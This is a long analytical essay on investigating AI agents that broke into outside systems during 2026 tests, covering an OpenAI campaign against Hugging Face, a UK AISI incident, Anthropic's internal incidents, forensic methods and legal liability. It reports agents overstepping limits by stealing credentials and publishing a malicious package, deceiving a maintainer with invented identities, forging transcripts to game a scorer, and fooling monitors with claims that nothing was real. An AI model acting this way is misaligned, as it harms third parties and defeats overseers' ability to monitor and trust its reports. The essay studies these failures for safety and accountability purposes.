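Other agents took such risks willingly. Some of the board's experiments could crash a volunteer's machine or destroy the target the volunteer needed for its own task. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. On July 9, one agent agreed to try to force a reset and never reported back. Its transcript ends just after the test, and other agents warned the board not to repeat the test.

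A later volunteer still had a very large budget. It hesitated over ending its run early so that others could learn about the scorer, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR found this case late in its investigation and could not determine how the experiment turned out.

That agent had already seen the flag for its task and believed the scorer would disqualify it whatever it did next, so by its own reckoning it was giving up very little. Cases like this are good evidence that the agents did not value continued running above everything else. They are weaker evidence against self-protection as a means to an end, because an agent that protects itself only to complete its task has no reason to keep running once the task is lost. None of the large projects METR describes aimed to keep agents running beyond their budgets. Some agents even tried to cause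 resets that would have returned their own memories to an earlier state.

It is harder to explain why the agents helped one another. METR found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and it did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others. The agents may have counted one another's success as part of what they were trying to achieve, or they may have been following a habit of collaboration that training had rewarded. METR's evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

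The board's first agent handed its work to a newcomer because the newcomer had more budget for it. METR calls the newcomer the first agent's designated successor, and the newcomer thought of the first agent as its predecessor. But the first agent was still running, and later tested a technique that others had posted. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion that a program with exact duplicates has little reason to preserve any particular running copy.

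Agents also tried to make their work outlast them. Two of them agreed to watch each other's altered programs in the store and restore any that disappeared. As METR understands it, they wanted the arrangement to survive if either agent crashed or finished. The arrangement preserved the altered programs, and most of the footholds in the table similarly preserved access or shared knowledge rather than the agents themselves.

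There is no sign that any agent copied a model's weights. OpenAI lists credentials, private datasets, some internal Hugging Face data and four private code repositories among the things its agents took, but no weights. Its staff later locked down the weights of the models involved as a precaution. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a private dataset of 731 MB, far smaller than a leading model. The agents had no obvious use for a copy of themselves, since OpenAI was already running thousands of agents on the same model and another copy would not have helped them learn how the scorer worked. METR did not assess the full extent of the security breach, so the evidence on weights comes mainly from OpenAI.

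### Who wrote the code, and who chose the goal?

The control script on Hugging Face's workers was ordinary code. The agents worked out that lasting access would be useful, and one of them wrote the script so that they could keep controlling those workers. Like Flame's start-up entry, it had an author who intended it to give continuing access. This complicates the usual contrast, in which malware persists because someone wrote code for it and an agent persists because persistence is useful. The first explanation is about how access is kept and the second is about why it is wanted, so both can be true of the same case.

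The incidents differ from Flame in who saw that persistence would be useful. In Flame's case, the people who wanted the information also chose persistence as a way to get it. OpenAI chose only the test, and the agents chose to keep access to Hugging Face's machines.

There are other cases in which one party writes the code and another chooses the goal. With the Toronto worm, people chose the goal and a model chose the attacks. In OpenAI's test, one agent might also write code to serve a goal that another had chosen. Agents reused working tools that others had posted, and of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer's assignments.

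Code plainly built to persist is therefore still good evidence that something intended persistence, but no longer that the intent was a person's. OpenAI's decision to train for tenacity and collaboration made some such behaviour more likely, but that does not mean OpenAI chose what the agent did.

### The British incident

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, a smaller incident began at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

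Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run out of 35, or about 3%. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 independent decisions to break the rules.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI attributes these acts to the agent's effort to solve its challenge and says nobody instructed it to deceive people.

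Another act is closer to persistence. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site where the project's developers shared their code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found the instructions and reused them. As at OpenAI, access passed from one run to another without any agent having to keep running. The leftover accounts and files are hard to explain as mere carelessness, since the agent made a point of telling others how to use them.

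AISI's agents, unlike OpenAI's, had permission to use the internet, and none tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. Nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That could explain some of the behaviour, in the same way as ExploitGym's impossible tasks. But the agent acted similarly in other runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

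AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left, and AISI found no resulting harm. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that failures of alignment had contributed. It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

### Test conditions and what the agents believed

Both incidents happened during tests that asked agents to break into computers. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards that normally block such work, to measure what the models could do. No one asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or the software project, but such an attack is a smaller departure from its task for an agent already told to break into one machine than for an office assistant. The incidents show that agents can gain footholds as a means to completing a task. They are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, especially since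 OpenAI found far fewer intrusions when it restored its products' instructions and harness.

The exact wording of the task matters too. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR's description of the instructions makes it unlikely that the prompt invited the attack, but other researchers cannot check whether some phrase encouraged agents to keep trying whatever the consequences.

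There is fairly clear evidence that OpenAI's agents did not think the attack was allowed. METR found agents stating that their task covered only the target server, not Hugging Face, and found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, another stopped short of deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access. Most carried on, sometimes reasoning that the task was impossible and that other agents were already taking part in the attack.

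Mythos 5's beliefs are harder to establish. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

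Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion about four earlier incidents of its own, in which Claude models got into real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In one of these, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals in these incidents beyond the assigned tasks. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, which is nearly the opposite of an agent trying to keep itself running.

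A mistaken belief that everything was simulated would not change what the footholds were for, because an account can help with a task whether the agent thinks it is real or pretend. The belief matters more for judging how much weight the agent gave to other people's interests. An agent that sincerely thought no one could be hurt may still have cared about harm, but one that would have gone ahead even if it had thought otherwise gave harm too little weight. In many cases, the reruns suggest that Mythos 5 would have gone ahead anyway, but a rerun is itself a simulation, and a model that recognises this may be right to say that nobody is at risk.

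## What can an investigator learn about why it happened?

Investigators of a worm have the program and the traces it left, but seldom its author's notes. From this evidence they have often worked out what a worm was for, and sometimes who wrote it. When they investigate an AI agent, its operator may have a written record of its reasoning, and researchers may be able to run the same model again from the moment before it acted. But investigators usually read malware on the assumption that a person wrote it for a reason, and this can mislead them when they study an agent's actions.

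### How analysts read malware

An analyst can find out what a program does by running it on an isolated machine and recording what changes, or by reading a reconstruction of its instructions, as Spafford did with the Morris worm. Either way, the analyst assumes that the program is fixed, so under the same conditions it will do the same thing on a victim's machine as in the laboratory. Some malware checks for signs of a laboratory and stays inactive if it finds them, but the code for that check is in the program, where the analyst can find it.

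To infer what a program's makers wanted from what it does, an investigator has to assume that people don't build things they have no use for. Nobody writes a module for recording sound by accident, so Flame's makers presumably wanted recordings. Spafford reasoned the same way about the Morris worm's one-in-seven rule and guessed a purpose close to the one that court documents later gave. The reasoning fails when a function is a mistake. A stuck counter in the worm kept some copies from looking for others, and an analyst who assumed all the code was deliberate could have thought the counter was meant to avoid that check.

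Identifying the author is harder. In *Software Forensics* (1993), Spafford and Stephen Weeber proposed identifying programmers by habits such as favourite data structures, recurring errors and, where the source code survives, layout and comments. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2018), Caliskan and colleagues showed that some habits remain in compiled programs. On programming contest entries, their software picked the right author from 100 candidates 96% of the time, and from 600 candidates 83% of the time.

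Contest entries suit this method because each has one known author and the researchers had other samples of that author's work. Malware often has several authors, and they borrow code from one another. Borrowed code that was never public can still help, because two programs that share it probably have a common source. Authors can also plant false clues. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, copied a piece of build data into it from a North Korean group's malware. Kaspersky's researchers exposed the forgery when they noticed that the data did not match the rest of the program.

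Investigators rarely rely on code alone. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) describe attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty. Technical evidence mostly shows how an intrusion worked. To work out who was responsible and why, investigators also need evidence about the victims, the timing and the politics.

### Where this reasoning fails for an agent

An analyst can read the control script that agents left on Hugging Face's workers like any other program. But the script only carried out orders chosen by a model running on OpenAI's computers. Even an analyst who had the model's weights could not read them as instructions.

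A single run also doesn't reliably show what the model would do next time. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, for up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. Someone with only the original transcript might conclude that this model stops when it recognises a real victim.

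An agent can write a tool in minutes with little effort, so the tool's existence is also weaker evidence of how much anyone wanted it. Many operators run the same model, so a distinctive coding style might at best identify the model, not who was running it or what task they had set.

### The first account of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion. The company could not identify the model, but thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

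The disclosure describes an "attacker" and an "adversary", and says the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. Hugging Face reported it to the police. Its analysts had used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from "decoy activity", a label that implies somebody was trying to mislead them. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence they had, because a person directing agents to steal data could have left very similar traces.

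On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the outside storage account that the agents had used. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its response, and reported that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package store.

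The credentials alone would have been weak evidence. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI says only that the match made a common incident possible. An internal OpenAI hostname and the same storage account also turned up, and coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for both. This evidence connected the intrusion to OpenAI's systems without relying on coding style, but it didn't show why the agents had done what they did there.

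### What the agents' files could show

Another group of investigators, at the security company HiddenLayer, had the agents' files but not their reasoning. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. The investigators catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. The uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

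Some of the files fit OpenAI and Hugging Face's earlier explanation that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Five files came from an earlier AI security evaluation and included the grader's feedback and the earlier agent's private notes. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for the names of the test suite and the group behind its grading service. An analyst with only these files could have made a good guess at the agents' purpose.

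But other tools went far beyond that purpose. They listed everything in a cloud account, examined stored backups and tried to reach a database, and one altered a container image for reasons HiddenLayer could not determine. Its researchers concluded that nothing in the files distinguished this toolkit from that of someone with much broader aims, and they left the question of motive to investigators with other evidence. METR's transcripts show that many agents went into Hugging Face without a clear idea of what they hoped to find, which partly explains why the tools covered so much.

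The tools were just as uneven in quality. On the same day, the agents produced sound encryption and an eight-line credential stealer with almost no error handling. HiddenLayer warns that analysts can no longer judge an adversary's skill by its best work, as they usually do.

The researchers also found a lot of pointless repetition. The agents built the same chain of access at least three times and guessed at filenames that a single directory listing would have given them. Hundreds of agents had taken part, and agents that share only some of their work will repeat one another even if each has a sensible plan. The repetition therefore probably didn't come from a single forgetful actor, although HiddenLayer thought it looked like the work of a highly capable actor with little memory and no coherent strategy. HiddenLayer did list several agents working in parallel among the possible causes.

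### What the transcripts add

METR and Redwood Research had access to the agents' reasoning, which neither Hugging Face nor HiddenLayer had. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for them to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it.

According to METR, these AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's write-up did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack.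 METR did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

The transcripts were not entirely accurate either. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to find. The agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. After one test, the agent noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked. Investigators can therefore use the reasoning in these transcripts to check the recorded actions.

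OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but nearly all the transcripts it selected came from agents that had used the main message board. The transcripts are good evidence of why those agents said they wanted access, but investigators can't use them to learn what distinguished those agents from the ones that never joined. They would also need transcripts from agents that had the same tasks and budgets but didn't join.

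METR also couldn't question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access to it. Experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol could not substitute for this, because Sol was trained differently and accounted for few of the attackers.

### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Something may influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

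More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's four incidents, all in exercises where Claude had to retrieve a secret from a practice target. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public store of Python software, expecting its practice target to install it. Fifteen outside systems did so instead, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
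- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down on schedule. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated system and left a remote-control script there.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. It did this in four separate runs.
- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its task had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It later entered a third party's system and changed the settings to make access easier.

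Anthropic missed the last of these when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, and found it only after locating more transcripts in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic said, based on the models' chains of thought, that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

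Mythos 5's answers to later questions gave one reason for doubt. Investigators paused its transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56% of cases to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

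Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated. In 44 of these, or 19%, the tools detected a signal that the surroundings were real, though the written reasoning contained no such doubt. The tools sometimes produce made-up content, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

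An unreliable chain of thought can mislead the software that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The monitor had accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real.

This is a serious problem for anyone asking what an agent believed, but it may be less serious for someone asking what a foothold was for. An agent on a long task has to keep track of its plan, and writing the plan down helps. An investigator can also check what the agent wrote against its later actions. If it wrote that it wanted an account in order to fetch a file, the investigator can see whether it then fetched the file. A statement that the victims are simulated doesn't help the agent carry out its plan in the same way, but it does make continuing seem acceptable. An investigator has more reason to distrust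 a statement like that, though an agent could also leave a motive out of its plans.

### Showing the same evidence to a fresh copy

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these results as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described them as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real in the other 27%.

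The two figures are not quite comparable, because the investigators asked the fresh copies for a verdict, while the original model gave its opinions unprompted. But this can't explain most of the difference, because the original model usually did take a position, and that position was nearly always that the results were simulated.

A bigger complication is that the fresh copies lacked context the original model had. The original model's instructions said it had no internet access, and it had started in a network that really was simulated. Both were good reasons to expect a simulation, so some of the difference may reflect sensible use of background information rather than bias. Researchers could separate the two by giving fresh copies the same instructions and background but leaving out the original model's plan and earlier actions.

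The order of events suggests that background information does not fully explain the model's behavior. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, more than a thousand actions later. Over that period, the instructions stayed the same and the model received more evidence that the internet was real.

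The internal research model showed a smaller difference. While it was trying to determine whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, compared with 66% for fresh copies. It was also more likely to acknowledge the bias when investigators asked.

### Replaying the decision

A fresh copy of a model can show that the original misread the evidence, but not that the misreading caused its actions. To test whether it did, researchers return the model to a point in its transcript, change something it has seen, and let it continue. If the model still behaves the same way, what they changed probably didn't cause the behaviour.

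Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same share as before. Attempts by the original route fell to zero only when Anthropic stated plainly that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

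Opus 4.7's actions seem to have depended instead on whether it thought it had permission. It approached the target in 69% of replays, and in 67% when there was evidence that the target was a real business. A notice on the target's system saying that access was forbidden cut the share to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero. Two agents can therefore commit much the same intrusion for different reasons, and an investigator who saw only the victim's logs could not tell which reason applied.

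Anthropic also found that a model's own recent actions could keep it going. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own steps came between the reminder and the decision. An action late in a long run may therefore result as much from the steps just before it as from any judgement about its usefulness.

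One replay gives more direct evidence on whether the internal research model sought access as a means to an end. Investigators changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise had broken. When they replayed the run from a point soon after its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. If it had wanted access to other systems for its own sake, it should have kept looking for it even with an easy way to end the task. The result fits the view that the model was trying to complete its assignment, but because the new instructions promised no penalty, it might also have been trying to avoid a bad score.

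The British study used larger changes. In August, AISI was unsure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Agents write summaries of their own work when a transcript becomes too long for the model to read at once. For the follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues edited one of these summaries from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project. They added up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real.

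With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every replay. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 replays. The model's claim that the maintainer was simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attack, because the model also attacked in conditions where it would have denied that claim.

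They think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it continue. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. They suspect that Mythos 5's motive was to finish the task but say this is hard to establish. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on the same day. The two teams had shared findings while working, so any agreement is not fully independent.

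Replays have several weaknesses as evidence:

- The model starts from a transcript in which it has already behaved badly, and may simply carry on.
- The wording of a question can change the result. Six of the seven models that AISI compared often attacked despite saying that it would cause harm, but only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.
- Another AI model invents the responses from the outside world, and the model under test may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it said that its tool results were fabricated 89% of the time.

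The last problem is likely to get worse as models become better at spotting simulations.

Those 100 scenarios also show why investigators should look at agents that stopped short of an attack. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, and the reasons it gave for going no further were mostly practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 did not develop and test one, mostly reasoning that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller. Opus 5.5's record is also uncertain because recent Claude models often suspected they were taking an alignment test.

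None of these replays changed how useful a foothold would be. To learn why an agent made a lasting account, researchers could return the agent to the step before it did so and tell it that the account would disappear immediately, or that its task needed no further access. An agent that had made the account as a means to another goal should then usually not make it. OpenAI could in principle run this test on its main July model, which did most of the damage and is still in restricted storage.

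### Looking for the cause in training

Even a perfect replay would show only what the model was responding to, not how it came to respond that way. To learn that, investigators need the developer's training records, which outsiders can rarely see.

Anthropic searched its records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found milder examples in training, such as the model arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, but these did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, as they in fact were. Anthropic suggests that training in so many artificial settings may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

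Like OpenAI's training records, these can show that a habit was present during training, but not that it produced the later behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from training two models differently from the same starting point. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises that reward respecting limits, including impossible tasks where the right response is to accept failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the partly trained version both started from.

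Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The comparison used only 12 scenarios and an AI grader, and concerns biased reasoning in general, so it cannot show that the missing exercises caused the PyPI attack.

Anthropic made a similar comparison for the attack on Hugging Face, using a simplified simulation with an impossible task and a message board where other agents had left notes. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This makes it more plausible that rewarded cheating contributed to what OpenAI's agents did, but those agents used different models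 with different training, and only OpenAI could run the same comparison on its own models.

The table sets out what an investigator can use for each question.

| Question | Evidence in malware | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | The code, and traces on the victim's systems | Traces and transcripts, which agents may have falsified |
| Would it do the same again? | Running the same code under the same conditions | Many replays from the same point, since one run may be unusual |
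| Where did it come from? | Coding style, reused private code, servers and accounts | Matching credentials, hostnames and accounts, then the operator's own records |
| What was a foothold for? | What the code does with it, assuming that someone built it for a reason | Stated plans checked against later actions, and replays that make the foothold useless |
| Did whoever chose the act know that it would harm real people? | The choice of victims, and the author's messages or testimony | Direct questions, fresh copies and readings of internal activity, none reliable alone |
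| Why was there a tendency to act this way? | The author's motives, usually from evidence outside the code | Training records, and comparisons between models trained differently |

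## Who is responsible when nobody chose the behaviour?

Robert Morris never meant his worm to overload so many machines, so the main question in his case was whether he had to intend that harm to be guilty. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. At the time, it punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby kept others from using them, causing losses of $1,000 or more. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and he argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to the losses as well as the access.

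In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to get into computers without permission, not that he meant to cause harm. An earlier version of the law had required a guilty state of mind for both the access and the harm, but Congress removed the second requirement in 1986. Morris also argued that he had accounts at several universities and had at most exceeded what they allowed. The judges pointed out that the worm misused mail and user-lookup programs and guessed passwords, and that he had built it to reach machines where he had no account. They upheld his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

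### Whose intent?

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would be committing a crime. But OpenAI meant its agents to break into practice machines, and there is no evidence that any employee wanted them inside Hugging Face. A company's intentions normally come from the people who work for it. Some agents did plan the intrusion, but nobody can prosecute a model, and no settled rule treats a model's plans as its company's.

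Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest a way round this in *AI Gone Rogue*. They point to a part of today's CFAA that applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some link to the internet could be reckless. That may be right, but recklessness in this provision concerns only the damage. The access must still be intentional, as in Morris's case, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

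They also cite a case in which a court allowed a CFAA claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally caused damage. Porsche had sent the update deliberately, just as Morris had released his worm. They acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Courts may also disagree about who is accessing a site when an AI agent acts for a user. In March 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, a district court barred Perplexity's browser agent, which shops on people's behalf, from Amazon's site. An appeals court lifted the ban in August because it thought the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. Those users had asked the agent to help them shop on Amazon. In OpenAI's test there was no such user, and nobody had asked for access to Hugging Face.

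Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he defines as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. American criminal law more often defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which would be easier to prove against OpenAI. Prosecutors would still need an offence that requires only recklessness about the access itself.

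### One account, four origins

Suppose a small accounting firm finds a hidden administrator account on its server and spends $40,000 confirming that nobody has stolen anything through it. How the account got there affects who could be responsible for that loss, but not its size.

| Origin of the account | Who knew what | Who could have prevented it | Legal theory that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
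| A malware author's code | The author knew the program would make such accounts, though perhaps not on this server | The author | Computer crime, with intent to gain access |
| An operator's order to an AI agent | The operator knew the target and the purpose; the developer knew at most that some customers would misuse the model | The operator, and perhaps the developer by blocking such requests | Computer crime by the operator, with the agent as a tool |
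| An agent's own plan | The operator knew the task; the developer may have known that its models break rules when stuck | The operator through limits and monitoring, the developer through training | Negligence, or an employer's kind of liability |
| A trained habit | Nobody knew of the account; the developer had records of what training rewarded | Mainly the developer | Negligence in training, or a defective product |

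The malware author can be responsible without knowing that the firm exists. Morris could not have listed the machines his worm would enter, and the court did not require him to. The operator who gives an order is in much the same position as the author, unless the order is vague. Someone who tells an agent to get certain files "whatever it takes" has not asked for a hidden account, but a court might decide that he deliberately avoided finding out how the agent would get them.

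If the agent planned the account itself, the closest human parallel is an employee. Employers generally pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer had forbidden the act, so a haulage firm pays when its driver speeds and hits a cyclist. The parallel is imperfect because the employer is liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and the law does not treat a model as capable of committing one. A court could still reason that a company should not escape liability by giving the driver's job to software.

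Rules about intent are hardest to apply when the behaviour is a habit. If the agent made the account because training had rewarded collecting access, its transcript may contain no plan that anyone could treat as an intention. Under a rule that relied on such plans, someone would have to compensate the firm for its $40,000 loss if the transcript contained a plan, but the firm would bear the same loss itself if it didn't.

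Whether an agent creates accounts as part of a plan or out of habit matters more for prevention than for blame. An agent that creates them only when its task is impossible will probably create fewer if the operator lets it report failure without penalty. That change will do little to stop an agent that creates them out of habit, which needs retraining or a block it can't control. Evidence about an agent's motive can therefore help a court decide whether people took sensible precautions, even if the motive makes nobody guilty.

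Responsibility is harder to divide when the developer and the operator are separate organisations. In the British incident, the operator was AISI, a public body. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI chose the test conditions, including internet access. But Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 and left out some exercises in respecting limits. Neither organisation chose the attack on the software project, but both could have made it less likely.

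### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
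3. For some of what it does, then, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, although people will still want to hold someone responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. The programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices. The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't choose that target. Blaming the machine makes little sense because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death.

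Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that present-day automated systems act as junior partners in work that people supervise. The people who set the goals, watch the system and can stop or change it are therefore responsible, much as a team leader is responsible for the team. OpenAI set the test and could have ended it at any time, but it supervised very little because its staff did not know what the agents were doing for most of July.

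A related reply is that people can be blamed for earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, an operator might be to blame for starting an agent, or for leaving it running, even without control over the agent's later plan. But this holds only if, when making that choice, the operator could have foreseen roughly what might go wrong. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest for harms that no reasonable person would have expected.

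Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the act to those it affected, no official who can account for it to the public, or nobody who felt obliged to prevent it. After the July intrusions, METR's and OpenAI's investigations provided much of the explanation. Blame for the break-in itself is still hard to assign because no person decided on it.

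Compensation is easier to assign than punishment, because a legislature can decide who pays for a certain kind of harm without finding that anyone chose it. Legislatures have done this for industrial accidents for more than a century through workers' compensation schemes. The responsibility gap is therefore a serious obstacle to punishing someone for the agent's decision, but not to making a company pay for the damage.

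### Treating the agent as if it had intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intent, companies could avoid it by using software that has none. They propose that the law instead apply objective standards that don't depend on actual intent to what AI systems do, and so to the people and organisations that use them. One such standard presumes that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Others require reasonable care, or impose liability regardless of fault.

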